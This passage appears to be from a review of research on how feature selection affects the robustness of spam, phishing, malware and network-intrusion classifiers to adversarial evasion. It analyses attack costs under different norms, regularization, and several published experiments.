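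Some kinds of rescaling make sense. *CaFA* (2025), a method for attacking classifiers of tabular data, counts how many features the attacker changes and measures the largest change after standardising each feature. Standardising is useful because a change of 1 means something different for age than for salary. It adjusts for each feature's scale but not for the number of features the classifier has.

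Phishing detection offers a good test of dividing by the feature count. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) priced each change to a website by how long it takes. One unit is something a phisher can do within a day, such as tidying up a link, while four units stand for weeks of work, such as building up a site's traffic. They trained four kinds of model on different sets of features and searched for the cheapest way past each one. The median cost was the same for all four kinds of model:

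| Features kept | Median cost of evasion | Cost divided by feature count |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 2 | 0.07 |
| 8, mostly about infrastructure | 2 | 0.25 |
| 7, all about presentation | 1 | 0.14 |

Dividing the phisher's effort by the number of features, which Allagan and colleagues don't do, makes the seven-feature set look about twice as robust as the full set, even though it takes half the effort to evade. By this measure, a designer makes a model look more robust by discarding the features that are hard for the phisher to change and keeping the easy ones.

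The eight-feature set also shows how much a single feature can matter. It includes features that are slow to change, such as domain age, but it also includes the site's security certificate, which takes little effort to change. Nearly all of the lowest-effort evasions start by changing the certificate. When the researchers assumed that phishers couldn't make infrastructure look fully legitimate in time, 17% to 19% of phishing sites had no way to evade detection by three of the four models. For the other sites, the median effort needed was still 2.

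### When the change per feature is fixed

The per-feature view suits attackers who make a small change to every feature. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, tested an attack that adds the same number to every feature of every input. Their dataset has more than 260 features, and dropping some of them reduces the total change this attack makes.

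They compared three selection methods and PCA. For an SVM, all four reduced the accuracy lost to the attack. For a decision tree, three helped, but recursive feature elimination, a wrapper-style method that repeatedly drops the least important features, increased the loss. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, no method helped consistently across the attacks they tried. They scored each model by how much accuracy it lost under attack, so a reduced model can score well partly because it had less accuracy to lose.

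Image research supports the same conclusion when the limit applies to each pixel. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that for many standard networks, vulnerability before training grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and their experiments show that larger images remain more vulnerable after ordinary training. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also reports that adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a classifier) get easier to construct as images get larger. But enlarging an image differs from selecting more features because it mostly adds pixels that resemble their neighbours.

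*Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) addresses the question more directly. It compares networks trained on selected pixels with networks that take the whole image as input, on the hypothesis that fewer inputs leave the attacker fewer options. It measures the attacker's effort with the L-infinity norm, under which raw and normalised effort are the same, so the choice of divisor doesn't affect the comparison.

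### Are attacks on small models easier to spot?

Bao and colleagues give another reason to divide the attacker's effort by the number of features. If an attack on a small model distorts the input more, it should look less like ordinary data, and a defender could detect it that way.

To test this, they use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of samples are. Their version amounts to dividing each sample by the sum of its feature values, averaging each set, and taking the squared distance between the two averages. They measure the distance from attacked samples to clean training samples, and use the distance from clean test samples to clean training samples as a baseline.

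On MNIST, attacked samples were 10 to 100 times as far from the training data as clean test samples, whatever the feature count. As the researchers removed features, both distances grew by roughly the same factor, so the gap between them widened. The paper concludes that attacks on smaller models are "exponentially easier to detect".

This doesn't follow, because the ratio stayed about the same. Measuring two people in millimetres instead of centimetres makes the measured difference in their heights ten times larger, but it doesn't make them easier to tell apart. A detector's alarm threshold depends on how much clean data vary, so if distances between clean samples grow tenfold, the threshold will tend to grow tenfold too.

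Some of the growth probably comes from the measure itself. After the division, the values in each sample add up to 1, so they are much larger on average with ten features than with 784, and the differences between them are larger too. Bao and colleagues report distances, not how many attacks a detector would catch at a given false-alarm rate, so they haven't shown that removing features helps with detection.

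MMD can still help a defender, with or without feature selection, if suspicious inputs arrive in batches. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, which inspired this part of the paper, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) could confidently detect batches of 50 attacked inputs. They point out that the test can't identify which inputs in a batch an attacker has altered. Detection also depends heavily on batch size. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that an MMD test on image data caught 91% of attacked batches of 100, but only 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. The test also responds to any difference from the reference data, even a harmless one.

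So this kind of detection suits a mail provider that receives hundreds of messages from one campaign, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to open a single PDF. Even the mail provider doesn't need to remove features from its filter, because a detector can examine words that the filter ignores. An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to evade it, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that attacks which search harder for a small change can defeat their approach.

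### Dropped words and words nobody listed

The paper comes closest to addressing feature cross-substitution when it distinguishes feature representation from feature selection. Leaving a spelling such as "prof1t" off the original feature list is a failure of representation, while selection removes only irrelevant or redundant features. Bao and colleagues expect a spammer to gain little from the removed features, as long as the original list was reasonable.

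The distinction is sound, and the conclusion is right for irrelevant words. Dropping "Tuesday" from a spam filter doesn't help a spammer evade it. Dropping a redundant word can, because words with similar meanings are often redundant. If the filter already checks for "money", also checking for "cash" may not make it more accurate, but without that second check a spammer can write "cash" instead of "money" to avoid the first.

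Feature selection doesn't necessarily remove every synonym. If some spammers write "cash" and others write "money", each word catches messages that the other misses, so a selection method that evaluates words together may keep both. It is most likely to drop substitutes that usually appear alongside a word the filter keeps, and those too rare in the training mail to matter, such as "claerance".

Li and Vorobeychik studied selection in this sense. Their filters kept only some of the words on a fixed list, so a spammer could switch to a word the designer had listed and then dropped. The distinction therefore doesn't answer their point. The 2018 experiments don't test that point either, because the attacks alter only the features the classifier uses and cannot swap one feature for another.

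Bao and colleagues suggest, as future work, a form of selection that might hold up better. In spam and malware detection, attackers only want to make bad inputs look good, so the designer could remove only the features that count as evidence that an input is legitimate. In the toy five-word filter, the designer would drop "meeting" and "regards" and keep "free", "winner" and "cheap". Before, a spammer could get the message through by deleting one suspicious word and adding both innocent ones. Now the spammer has to delete all three suspicious words, which is still three changes but removes much more of the sales pitch. The drawback is that mentioning a meeting no longer helps a legitimate email that offers a free lunch get through the filter.

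## Linear classifiers: why the type of attack decides the answer

When Bao and colleagues cut their digit classifier from 784 pixels to 10, L1 attacks became easier and L-infinity attacks became harder, on the same images. Their classifiers were linear, so a short calculation can explain the difference. It also predicts when dropping features will help or hurt robustness.

### The smallest change that works

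A linear classifier gives an input $x$ the score $g(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and labels it malicious if the score is zero or more. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$. To evade detection, the attacker therefore needs a $\delta$ that lowers the score by more than $g(x)$.

An attacker with an L1 cost pays for the total change. One unit of change to feature $j$ lowers the score by $|w_j|$, so the best plan is to spend everything on the feature with the largest weight. An attacker with an L-infinity cost pays only for the largest single change. Once one feature has moved, moving all the others just as far is free, so each unit lowers the score by the sum of the absolute weights. With an L2 cost, the best plan is to change each feature in proportion to its weight, and each unit lowers the score by the Euclidean length of $w$. The minimum evasion costs are therefore

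$$c_1=\frac{g(x)}{\max_j|w_j|}\qquad c_2=\frac{g(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}\qquad c_\infty=\frac{g(x)}{\sum_j|w_j|}$$

Mathematicians call each denominator the dual norm of the attacker's cost measure.

Dropping features changes both parts of the fraction. A malicious input usually scores lower because the classifier has less evidence against it, which makes evasion easier. The denominator may also shrink, which makes evasion harder. For an L-infinity attacker, the denominator shrinks with every feature the designer drops. For an L1 attacker, it shrinks only if the designer drops the feature with the largest weight, which selection methods are least likely to drop.

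### Strong features and weak ones

Suppose a linear classifier has 100 equally useful features and $b$ is zero. Each feature has a weight of 1 and averages 0.5 in malicious inputs and −0.5 in legitimate ones. A typical malicious input scores 50. If the designer keeps only ten of the features, it scores 5.

Now suppose only ten of the 100 features are that good. The other 90 each have a weight of 0.1 and average 0.05 in malicious inputs. A typical malicious input scores 5.45, and dropping the weak features lowers this to 5.

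| Features in the classifier | Score | L1 cost | L2 cost | L-infinity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equally useful | 50 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 of those 100 | 5 | 5 | 1.58 | 0.5 |
| 10 strong and 90 weak | 5.45 | 5.45 | 1.65 | 0.29 |
| The 10 strong ones alone | 5 | 5 | 1.58 | 0.5 |

Dropping 90 good features reduces the total change an attacker must make, measured in L1 distance, by nine tenths. The designer might not notice the problem during testing. If each feature varies around its average with independent, normally distributed noise and a standard deviation of 0.5, the ten-feature classifier mislabels about one ordinary input in 1,300, so it would probably make no mistakes on a test set of a few hundred emails.

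Dropping the 90 weak features barely affects the size of the change an attacker needs under L1 or L2, but raises the size needed under L-infinity by about 70%. The weak features hold 9 of the 19 units of weight but supply only 8% of the score. Keeping them gives the classifier very little extra evidence, while an attacker who can change every feature at once has 90 more to exploit. Selection methods try to drop features like these, which is probably why Bao and colleagues saw such a large gain against L-infinity attacks.

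The example also shows what goes wrong when they divide the change each attack needs by $f^{1/p}$, where $f$ is the number of features. With equally useful features, the result is 0.5 for all three attacks, whether the classifier has 100 features or ten, even though the total change needed under L1 falls from 50 to 5. With strong and weak features, dropping the weak ones raises the divided L1 value from about 0.05 to 0.5, although the total change needed falls by 8%.

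So far the remaining weights have stayed the same, but retraining usually changes them. Take a classifier with just two features, "money" and "cash", which always appear together in the training mail. Ridge regression might give each a weight of 0.5, while the lasso might give one a weight of 1 and drop the other. An email with both words scores the same either way. But the smallest change that evades the lasso classifier is half as large in L1 and 29% smaller in L2, while in L-infinity it is the same size. Dropping a redundant feature can therefore make a classifier easier to evade, even though it removes no information, because the remaining feature takes on the dropped feature's weight.

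### Features that can only switch

Under the L1 formula, an attacker can put the whole change into one feature. In the classifier with 100 equal features, that would mean moving a single feature by 50, which is impossible if the feature records whether a word is present.

Suppose instead that each feature can only switch between 0.5 and −0.5. If the features are equally useful, each switch lowers the score by 1, so an attacker needs 51 switches to cross the boundary. With ten features, the attacker needs six. The L1 distance now equals the number of changed words, and selection is about as harmful as before.

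When the weights differ, the number of words an attacker must switch depends on the several largest weights, and the L1 formula gives only a lower limit. An attacker must switch six words to get an email with all ten strong words past the filter, whether or not the filter also uses the 90 weak words. A spam filter can drop weak words like these without becoming easier to evade, as long as none of them is a substitute for a strong one.

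Some attackers can change features in only one direction. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, for example, the attacker can only add keywords to a PDF file, so the only useful keywords are those with negative weights, which count as evidence that the file is legitimate. The denominator in the L1 formula then becomes the largest absolute value among those weights. A single keyword with a large negative weight is therefore enough to make the classifier easy to evade, whatever the other weights are.

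### A penalty is a guess about the attacker

Designers don't usually choose weights with these formulas in mind. They do usually add a penalty on the weights to prevent overfitting, and Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that such a penalty amounts to training against an attacker. For an SVM,

$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\ \sum_i h\big(y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big)\;=\;\min_{w,b}\ c\,\|w\|_*+\sum_i h\big(y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)$$

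Here $h(m)=\max(0,1-m)$ is the SVM's usual loss, $y_i$ is 1 or −1, and $\delta_i$ is the change an adversary makes to training example $i$. The total size of these changes can't exceed $c$. On the right, a penalty on the dual norm of the weights, $\|w\|_*$, replaces the adversary.

The theorem requires that no straight boundary separates the training data perfectly. Every linear classifier then has at least one example on the wrong side, where the loss rises at a constant rate as the example moves further from the boundary. An adversary who uses the whole budget on that example adds exactly $c\,\|w\|_*$ to the total loss. Splitting the budget among several examples can't add more, because no example's loss can rise faster.

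Each common penalty therefore matches a particular kind of attacker:

| Attacker's cost | Matching penalty | Typical effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (total change) | Largest absolute weight | Many weights of equal size |
| L2 (Euclidean length) | Euclidean length of the weights | Small weights, few of them exactly zero |
| L-infinity (largest single change) | Sum of absolute weights, as in the lasso | Many weights of exactly zero |

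The lasso is thus a defence against someone who changes every feature slightly, but it is poorly suited to stopping a spammer, who changes a few words completely. Xiao and colleagues wrote that evasion attacks are more effective against sparse algorithms, which leave most weights at zero. That claim is too broad, because sparse weights are, in theory, the right choice against L-infinity attacks.

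The theorem matches penalties to attackers, but it doesn't guarantee that a classifier is safe. The adversary has a single budget $c$ for the whole training set, so moving one example by $c$ leaves nothing for the others, whereas a real spammer alters every message. If each example gets its own budget $\varepsilon$, the loss on example $i$ becomes $h\big(y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)$. The same norm now appears inside the loss, so examples classified correctly by a large enough margin add nothing. Designers also tend to choose the penalty's strength by ordinary accuracy, and the resulting value may correspond to a very weak attacker.

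Xu and colleagues treat new data in general, not only data altered by an attacker, as a disturbed copy of the training data. They suggest splitting the training set in half and comparing the halves to see what kind of disturbance to expect. That could help with noise, but it wouldn't reveal how a spammer will behave unless the training mail already contains the spammer's tricks.

### Training against an attacker

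Adversarial training gives each example its own budget and trains the model on the worst case. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, asked which penalty to add to it. They calculated the exact error of linear classifiers in the limit where the numbers of features and training examples grow together. They found that the matching penalty from the table could significantly improve both robustness and accuracy. When data were scarce, the choice of penalty mattered more as the attacks grew larger.

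The extra penalty helps even though adversarial training already contains the dual norm, because a classifier can overfit to attacks on its training examples as well as to the examples themselves, and a penalty limits this. The calculation assumes features with independent Gaussian values and labels that follow a linear rule, possibly with some noise. Word counts are very different from this, so the general pattern is more likely than the size of the gains to carry over to spam.

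Adversarial training can also select features. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, studied a close variant of it for networks with one hidden layer. They proved that as the data and the network grow and the attacks shrink, training selects one of the most accurate classifiers based on its gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each input feature. For L-infinity attacks, the selected classifier minimises the average sum of absolute gradient values plus a measure of the network's complexity. In a linear classifier the gradient is $w$, and this quantity becomes $\|w\|_1+\alpha\|w\|_2$, where $\alpha$ depends on how strongly the designer penalises large weights relative to the size of the attacks. This is close to the elastic net, which sets some weights to zero.

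A designer who trains a linear classifier against L-infinity attacks may therefore end up with fewer features without having set out to select any. Training against L2 attacks shouldn't have this effect, and in the paper's experiments with image networks it didn't make gradients any sparser. (In a network, the gradient differs from image to image, so a sparse gradient doesn't mean that the network ignores the same pixels every time.)

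### Five machines and an attacker who changes few words

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested whether matching the penalty to the attacker makes a practical difference. They trained five SVMs that differed only in their penalty: the standard L2 norm, the L1 norm, the elastic net, the infinity norm (which penalises only the largest weight), and a new penalty of their own.

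The spam data had 200 features, each recording whether an email contained a particular word. The malware data had 114, each counting a keyword in a PDF file. Each SVM was trained on 500 examples. The attacker knew its weights and changed a growing number of words or keywords, but could only add keywords to the PDF files.

The infinity-norm SVM held up best on both datasets, as the theory predicts for attackers who change few features. The authors concluded that it can "drastically outperform" the standard SVM against such attacks. This is good evidence that the penalty matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of feature count. All five machines started from the same features, and they differed both in how evenly they spread the weight and in how many weights they set to zero. The authors also tuned each machine with a formula that rewarded even weights and zero weights as well as accuracy,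 so the results don't reflect the penalties alone.

The infinity-norm SVM has a drawback for anyone who wants a small model, which is that it keeps nearly every feature. The researchers' new penalty, which they call octagonal, is a compromise:

$$(1-\rho)\,\|w\|_1+\rho\,\|w\|_\infty$$

The L1 part sets weights to zero, and the other part keeps any weight from growing too large. The designer chooses $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and lower values give fewer features. In the experiments, the octagonal SVM was reasonably secure with far fewer features than the infinity-norm SVM. By the reasoning of Xu and colleagues, it also corresponds to a particular type of attacker, who can change every feature slightly and, within a separate limit, change a few of them a lot.

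Demontis and colleagues also altered an image of a nine to get classifiers to label it an eight. The infinity-norm and octagonal SVMs were more secure when the attacker had an L1 budget, and the standard and elastic-net SVMs were more secure when the budget was L2. These results also fit the theory, but they show only one image.

### Digits with fewer and fewer pixels

In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) changed the number of nonzero weights directly. They trained ten linear classifiers to tell ones from sevens in MNIST, with an average accuracy of 99.17%. They then removed the smallest third of the remaining weights, retrained, and repeated this 16 times. By the end, 99.74% of the weights were zero, so the classifiers used only about two of the 784 pixels.

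Against L-infinity attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.1, the classifiers generally became more accurate as pruning removed pixels, until they had so few left that they began to fail on unaltered images too. They did not become more robust to L2 attacks. The average change needed to fool a classifier stayed about the same or fell slightly, for example by half a percent, from 2.0103 to 2.0009, after the first round of pruning. This average began to fall well before accuracy on unaltered images did, so measuring only that accuracy would have missed the early decline.

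Their theory explains the difference. Let $m$ be the pixel-by-pixel gap between the average 1 and the average 7 among correctly classified images. For a given accuracy, robustness to L2 attacks is proportional to $w\cdot m/\|w\|_2$. This is largest when each weight is proportional to the gap for its pixel, which normally means using every pixel that differs. For L-infinity attacks, $w\cdot m/\|w\|_1$ sets an upper limit on robustness, and it is largest when all the weight is on the single pixel with the biggest gap. A one-pixel classifier would make many ordinary mistakes, so in practice the best number of pixels is between one and all of them.

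Guo and colleagues didn't test L1 attacks, which matter most for spam. For these attacks, the same reasoning gives $w\cdot m/\|w\|_\infty$, which is largest when every useful pixel has the same weight.

In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) trained a linear SVM that told images of threes from sevens with 98.2% accuracy. An L-infinity attack that changed each pixel by up to an eighth of its full range reduced accuracy to zero. They then rewrote each image as a sum of simple patterns called wavelets, kept only the strongest 2% and retrained the SVM. Accuracy under attack rose to 94.6%, even when the attacker knew about the defence. However, the 2% kept can differ from one image to the next, so the classifier can still respond to any part of an image. The result supports the idea that an L-infinity attacker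 gains from having many inputs to change, but it doesn't show that a fixed selection of features would work as well.

### Can an L1 penalty stop a spammer?

Wang, Liu and Chawla (2014), in *On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning*, concluded that an L1 penalty is the best defence against sparse attacks, in which the attacker changes only a few features. This seems to contradict all of the above. They pointed out that a spammer attacks this way because the message must still work as spam. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2018) repeated the advice in a longer journal version, *Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning*. Demontis and colleagues cite the 2014 paper for the distinction between sparse and dense attacks, but they recommend the infinity norm against sparse ones.

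Both recommendations can be right, depending on how the attacker picks the few features to change. Suppose the attacker picks them at random from all $d$ features, including those the classifier ignores, and changes each by one unit in the direction that lowers the score. Each change then lowers the score by $\|w\|_1/d$ on average. The effect of the attack therefore depends on the sum of absolute weights, as it does for an L-infinity attacker, so the lasso is the right penalty.

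In the classifier with 100 equally useful features, a random attacker needs about 50 changes to bring the score down to zero. If the classifier keeps only ten of those features, the attacker still needs about 50, because nine in ten changes affect features the classifier ignores. With ten strong and 90 weak features, dropping the weak ones raises the number of changes needed from about 29 to about 50. Feature selection looks harmless or even helpful against a random attacker. But against an attacker who knows the weights, keeping only ten of the equally useful features reduces the number of changes needed from 50 to 5.

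A simulation in which the attacker picks features at random would therefore favour an L1 penalty, but it would poorly predict how the filter performs against a competent spammer. A spammer who knows which words the filter uses can estimate their weights by training a substitute filter. The case for the L1 penalty is strongest when attackers can't discover the word list, so a designer would have to be confident of keeping it secret.

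### Weight evenness as a shortcut

If L1 attackers go for the heaviest features, a designer might hope to judge a classifier just by looking at how evenly it spreads its weight. Kolcz and Teo's advice to spread weight evenly led to a measure called weight evenness. Let $|w_{(1)}|\ge|w_{(2)}|\ge\dots\ge|w_{(d)}|$ be the absolute weights from largest to smallest. Then

$$E=\frac{2}{d-1}\left[d-\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}|w_{(i)}|}{\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_{(j)}|}\right]$$

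The fraction is the top $k$ features' share of the total weight. $E$ is 1 if all weights are equal and 0 if one feature has all the weight.

Zhang and colleagues hoped to use evenness in their selection method because it takes far less computation than simulating attacks. To test this idea, they trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 examples each and found almost no correlation between the evenness of a classifier's weights and how hard it was to evade. They suggest that evenness fails because it depends only on the weights, not on the data.

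A simpler version of the measure, which Demontis and colleagues use, makes the problem easy to see:

$$E'=\frac{\|w\|_1}{d\,\|w\|_\infty}=\frac{c_1}{d\,c_\infty}$$

The score $g(x)$ is the numerator of both $c_1$ and $c_\infty$, so it cancels out of evenness. Evenness therefore does not measure how far malicious inputs are from the boundary, which is one of the two factors that determine the cost of evasion. In the example with ten strong and 90 weak features, dropping the weak ones raises $E'$ from 0.19 to 1, because the ten remaining weights are all equal, but the L1 cost falls from 5.45 to 5. With 100 equally useful features, dropping 90 leaves $E'$ at 1 but reduces the L1 cost by nine tenths.

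Uneven weights may still do harm despite the near-zero correlation. The 200 classifiers may not have differed much in evenness, and $c_1$ does rise in step with $E'$ among classifiers with the same number of features and the same L-infinity cost. But $E'$ can mislead when the attacker's options are limited. On the PDF files, the octagonal SVM was more secure than the standard one despite having less even weights. Demontis and colleagues say this is because the attacker could only add keywords, whereas $E'$ counts every weight.

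A designer hardly needs the shortcut for a linear classifier. Dividing the average score of the malicious examples by the largest weight directly gives the average L1 change needed to evade the classifier, with about as little computation. If the features record only whether a word is present, the designer can sort the weights once and then count how many words a spammer would have to change in each message.

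## Network intrusion detectors with 12 to 123 features

A linear classifier responds to each feature in the same way for every input, so its weights show where it is weak. A neural network's response to a feature depends on the rest of the input, so researchers usually have to attack the neural network to measure its robustness. elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 configurations of a network intrusion detector this way. The detector classifies network traffic as malicious or benign.

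The detectors use summaries of flows, not the contents of the traffic. A flow is one exchange between two computers, and its features include its duration, the number of packets and the average time between packets. The data come from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public collection of ordinary traffic and staged attacks. The version used corrects errors in the original features and labels.

Preprocessing produced 123 features. Many are measurements, which the researchers rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Others come from one-hot encoding, which turns a category into several features and sets one to 1 and the rest to 0. For example, a flow to a web server has a 1 for "web" and a 0 for every other application.

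elShehaby and Matrawy ranked the features with an ANOVA F-test, which compares how much a feature differs between classes with how much it varies within them. They kept the top 12, 30, 50, 75 or 100, or all 123, and trained networks with one to five hidden layers on each set. With no attacker, 12 features were too few and 30 were enough:

| Features kept | F1 score | Malicious flows missed |
|---|---|---|
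| 12 | 0.960 to 0.978 | 4.2% to 5.4% |
| 30 | 0.995 to 1.000 | 0.02% to 0.09% |
| 123 | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.02% to 0.04% |

The F1 score combines the share of malicious flows that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Accuracy was above 99.5% even with 12 features, because most of the traffic is benign. The top 12 features also account for about 95% of the total F-test score. A designer who looked only at those two figures could easily choose 12 features and end up with a detector that misses about one malicious flow in 20.

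### More features, more successful attacks

The researchers used three attacks based on the gradient of the network's error, which is how fast the error changes as each feature changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every feature once by ε, in whichever direction raises the error. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps and keeps each feature within ε of its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point within that range.

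Attacks generally succeeded more often as the number of features grew. In several configurations, however, the success rate fell from 12 to 30 features before rising, and at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 attacks succeeded more often against the 12-feature networks than the 30-feature ones. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that when a network relies on only 12 heavily weighted features, even a small change disturbs an important one.

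The results without an attacker fit a slightly different explanation. The 18 features added after the first 12 clearly carry useful information, so they probably move malicious flows further from the decision boundary. Beyond 30, extra features barely improve detection but still give the attack more inputs to change. Strong and weak features have these same respective effects in a linear classifier. But all six feature sets come from one ranking of one dataset, so the best number of features could be quite different elsewhere.

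In an earlier experiment with 78 features (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2025, *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*), a network with one hidden layer still detected 70% of malicious flows under FGSM at ε = 0.1, while a network with five hidden layers detected none. The deeper networks also had wider layers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

The 2026 study also measures how much an attack lowers the probability that a network assigns to the correct class, and reports that feature count hardly affects this. These figures are hard to interpret because the deepest networks show very little drop, even though attacks on them succeed most often. A successful attack must push the correct class's probability below that of another class. The study may instead have measured the network's confidence in whichever class it picks.

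### Why input size might matter

elShehaby and Matrawy cite the theory of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, which predicts that networks with more inputs are more vulnerable. A small L-infinity attack raises a network's error by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, one for each feature. Before training, designers usually give a network random weights whose typical size shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, so that signals neither grow nor fade between layers. With $d$ inputs, each gradient value is then roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt d$, and adding up $d$ of them gives

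$$\varepsilon\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_j}\right|\;\propto\;\varepsilon\cdot d\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\;=\;\varepsilon\sqrt d$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error. Going from 12 features to 123 should therefore make an attack about 3.2 times as damaging.

The proof assumes that the network's units are ReLUs, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, and that they block half their inputs regardless of the weights. It also assumes that the weights average zero, are uncorrelated and have a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit. These assumptions are reasonable at the start of training but don't hold afterwards.

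Even so, vulnerability grew as predicted in the trained networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested. But they made larger images by copying the pixels of small photographs, which adds no information, while the features ranked 13th to 30th in the intrusion data carry some. That may be why the theory fails to predict the dip at 30 features.

The theory gives a different answer when the attacker has a fixed L2 budget. The Euclidean length of the gradient of the network's outputs doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so at the start of training this attacker gains nothing from extra features. This matters because elShehaby and Matrawy hold the change per feature fixed, which makes the whole attack larger as features are added. At ε = 0.1, the sizes are:

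| Features | Largest single change | Euclidean size | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 3.0 |
| 123 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 12.3 |

At the same ε, an attack on 123 features has 3.2 times the Euclidean size of an attack on 12, and in theory the damage should grow by the same factor. The higher success rates may therefore reflect larger attacks rather than weaker detectors. One could roughly check this by comparing 12-feature networks at ε = 0.3 with 123-feature networks at ε = 0.1, where the Euclidean sizes are 1.04 and 1.11. elShehaby and Matrawy used both values of ε but did not make this comparison.

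The uniform-shift attack that Meymani and Razavi-Far tested has the same problem. Under that attack, a neural network also lost less accuracy after all four kinds of feature reduction.

### A small network against adversarial training

elShehaby and Matrawy recommend one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU units, a combination they call a "no-defense defense". They compared it with networks of four or five hidden layers that used all 123 features and had been through adversarial training. At ε = 0.5, attacks on the small network succeeded less than 30% of the time. Against the deep ReLU networks they succeeded more than half the time, and against deep networks with two smoother kinds of unit, tanh and ELU, almost always.

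This is a good result for the small network, but it is weak evidence about the effect of feature count because the two models also differ in depth and training. Separating these effects would require at least a shallow network with all 123 features and an adversarially trained network with 30.

Adversarial training also did much better in other experiments. In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2024), it cut one attack's success rate from 60% to 4% and another's from 20% to under 1% on a different traffic dataset. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues got a better balance of accuracy and robustness from adversarial training on full-size photographs than on shrunken ones. This suggests that, at least for images, keeping the inputs and training against attacks can work better than discarding inputs.

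The ReLU results are also open to doubt. Attacks succeeded much less often against ReLU units than against tanh or ELU, which elShehaby and Matrawy attribute to gradient masking. A ReLU's output is flat for negative signals, so the attack has less of a gradient to follow. But this can make an attack fail without making the network any safer, since a successful change may still exist. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that other researchers have broken defences based on masked gradients by approximating the gradients. Attacks that don't rely on the network's own gradients would help show how much of the ReLU advantage is real.

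### Dropping the features that attacks change most

In an earlier experiment, McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues chose features by their vulnerability instead of their F-test score (*Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*). They trained a classifier on CICIDS2017, an older dataset of the same kind, to recognise distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. They then attacked the classifier with FGSM, dropped the feature that had changed most, retrained and repeated.

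Accuracy under attack rose from 58.6% to 78.6%, with no loss on unaltered traffic. The results varied between training runs, with standard deviations of 15 and 8 percentage points. Stronger attacks required removing more features. Cutting to about 50 features cancelled the effect of the attack at ε = 0.05, and cutting to about 20 did so at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.15 some of the damage remained even with 20 features.

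When McCarthy and colleagues instead added features in the order the dataset lists them, accuracy under attack rarely passed 60% at any feature count. This suggests the choice of features mattered more than the number. They acknowledge that a real attacker would have to leave some features unchanged. For instance, changing the destination port would stop the traffic from reaching its target.

### Traffic that cannot exist

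The attacks in both experiments work in feature space, altering the numbers a detector reads and not the traffic itself. They can change a one-hot feature for web traffic from 0 to 0.3, although its value in a real flow is always 0 or 1. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has fewer than 90 features before encoding, so more than a quarter of the 123 must come from one-hot encoding. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) also points out that the number of packets limits the number of bytes, so an attack that ignores this limit can produce records that no real flow could generate.

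In their 2025 paper, elShehaby and Matrawy defend testing in feature space, arguing that any change to traffic eventually becomes a change to features. Such a test is therefore a reasonable worst case for a single detector. But it is a poor way to compare detectors with different numbers of features, because it probably exaggerates the danger more for those that use more.

A feature-space attack on 123 features can set all 123 numbers independently, but a real intruder controls far fewer. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) treats only five features of this traffic as directly adjustable: the packet count and total packet length in each direction, and the duration. It then recalculates the features that depend on them. Adding one of those dependent features to a detector gives a feature-space attack another number to change without giving the intruder a new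 way to alter the traffic.

Extra features may hinder the intruder. Delaying packets changes the flow's duration, the gaps between packets and the number of packets per second at once, and some of these changes may make the flow look more suspicious. elShehaby and Matrawy call such side effects "collateral damage" in their perturb-ability paper.

Restricting an attack to realistic changes can greatly reduce its effect. In Zaro (2026), *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, attacks could alter only the 42 of 82 features that a sender can influence. A random forest still detected over 99% of the altered flows at ε = 0.5, although a convolutional neural network detected only 19%. By contrast, the random forest in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* lost 73 percentage points of accuracy at ε = 0.01. Its 30 features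 included the flow's ID and timestamp, and the attack wasn't limited to features a sender can influence. The two experiments also used different data and attacks, so the restriction probably explains only part of the difference between the random forests' results.

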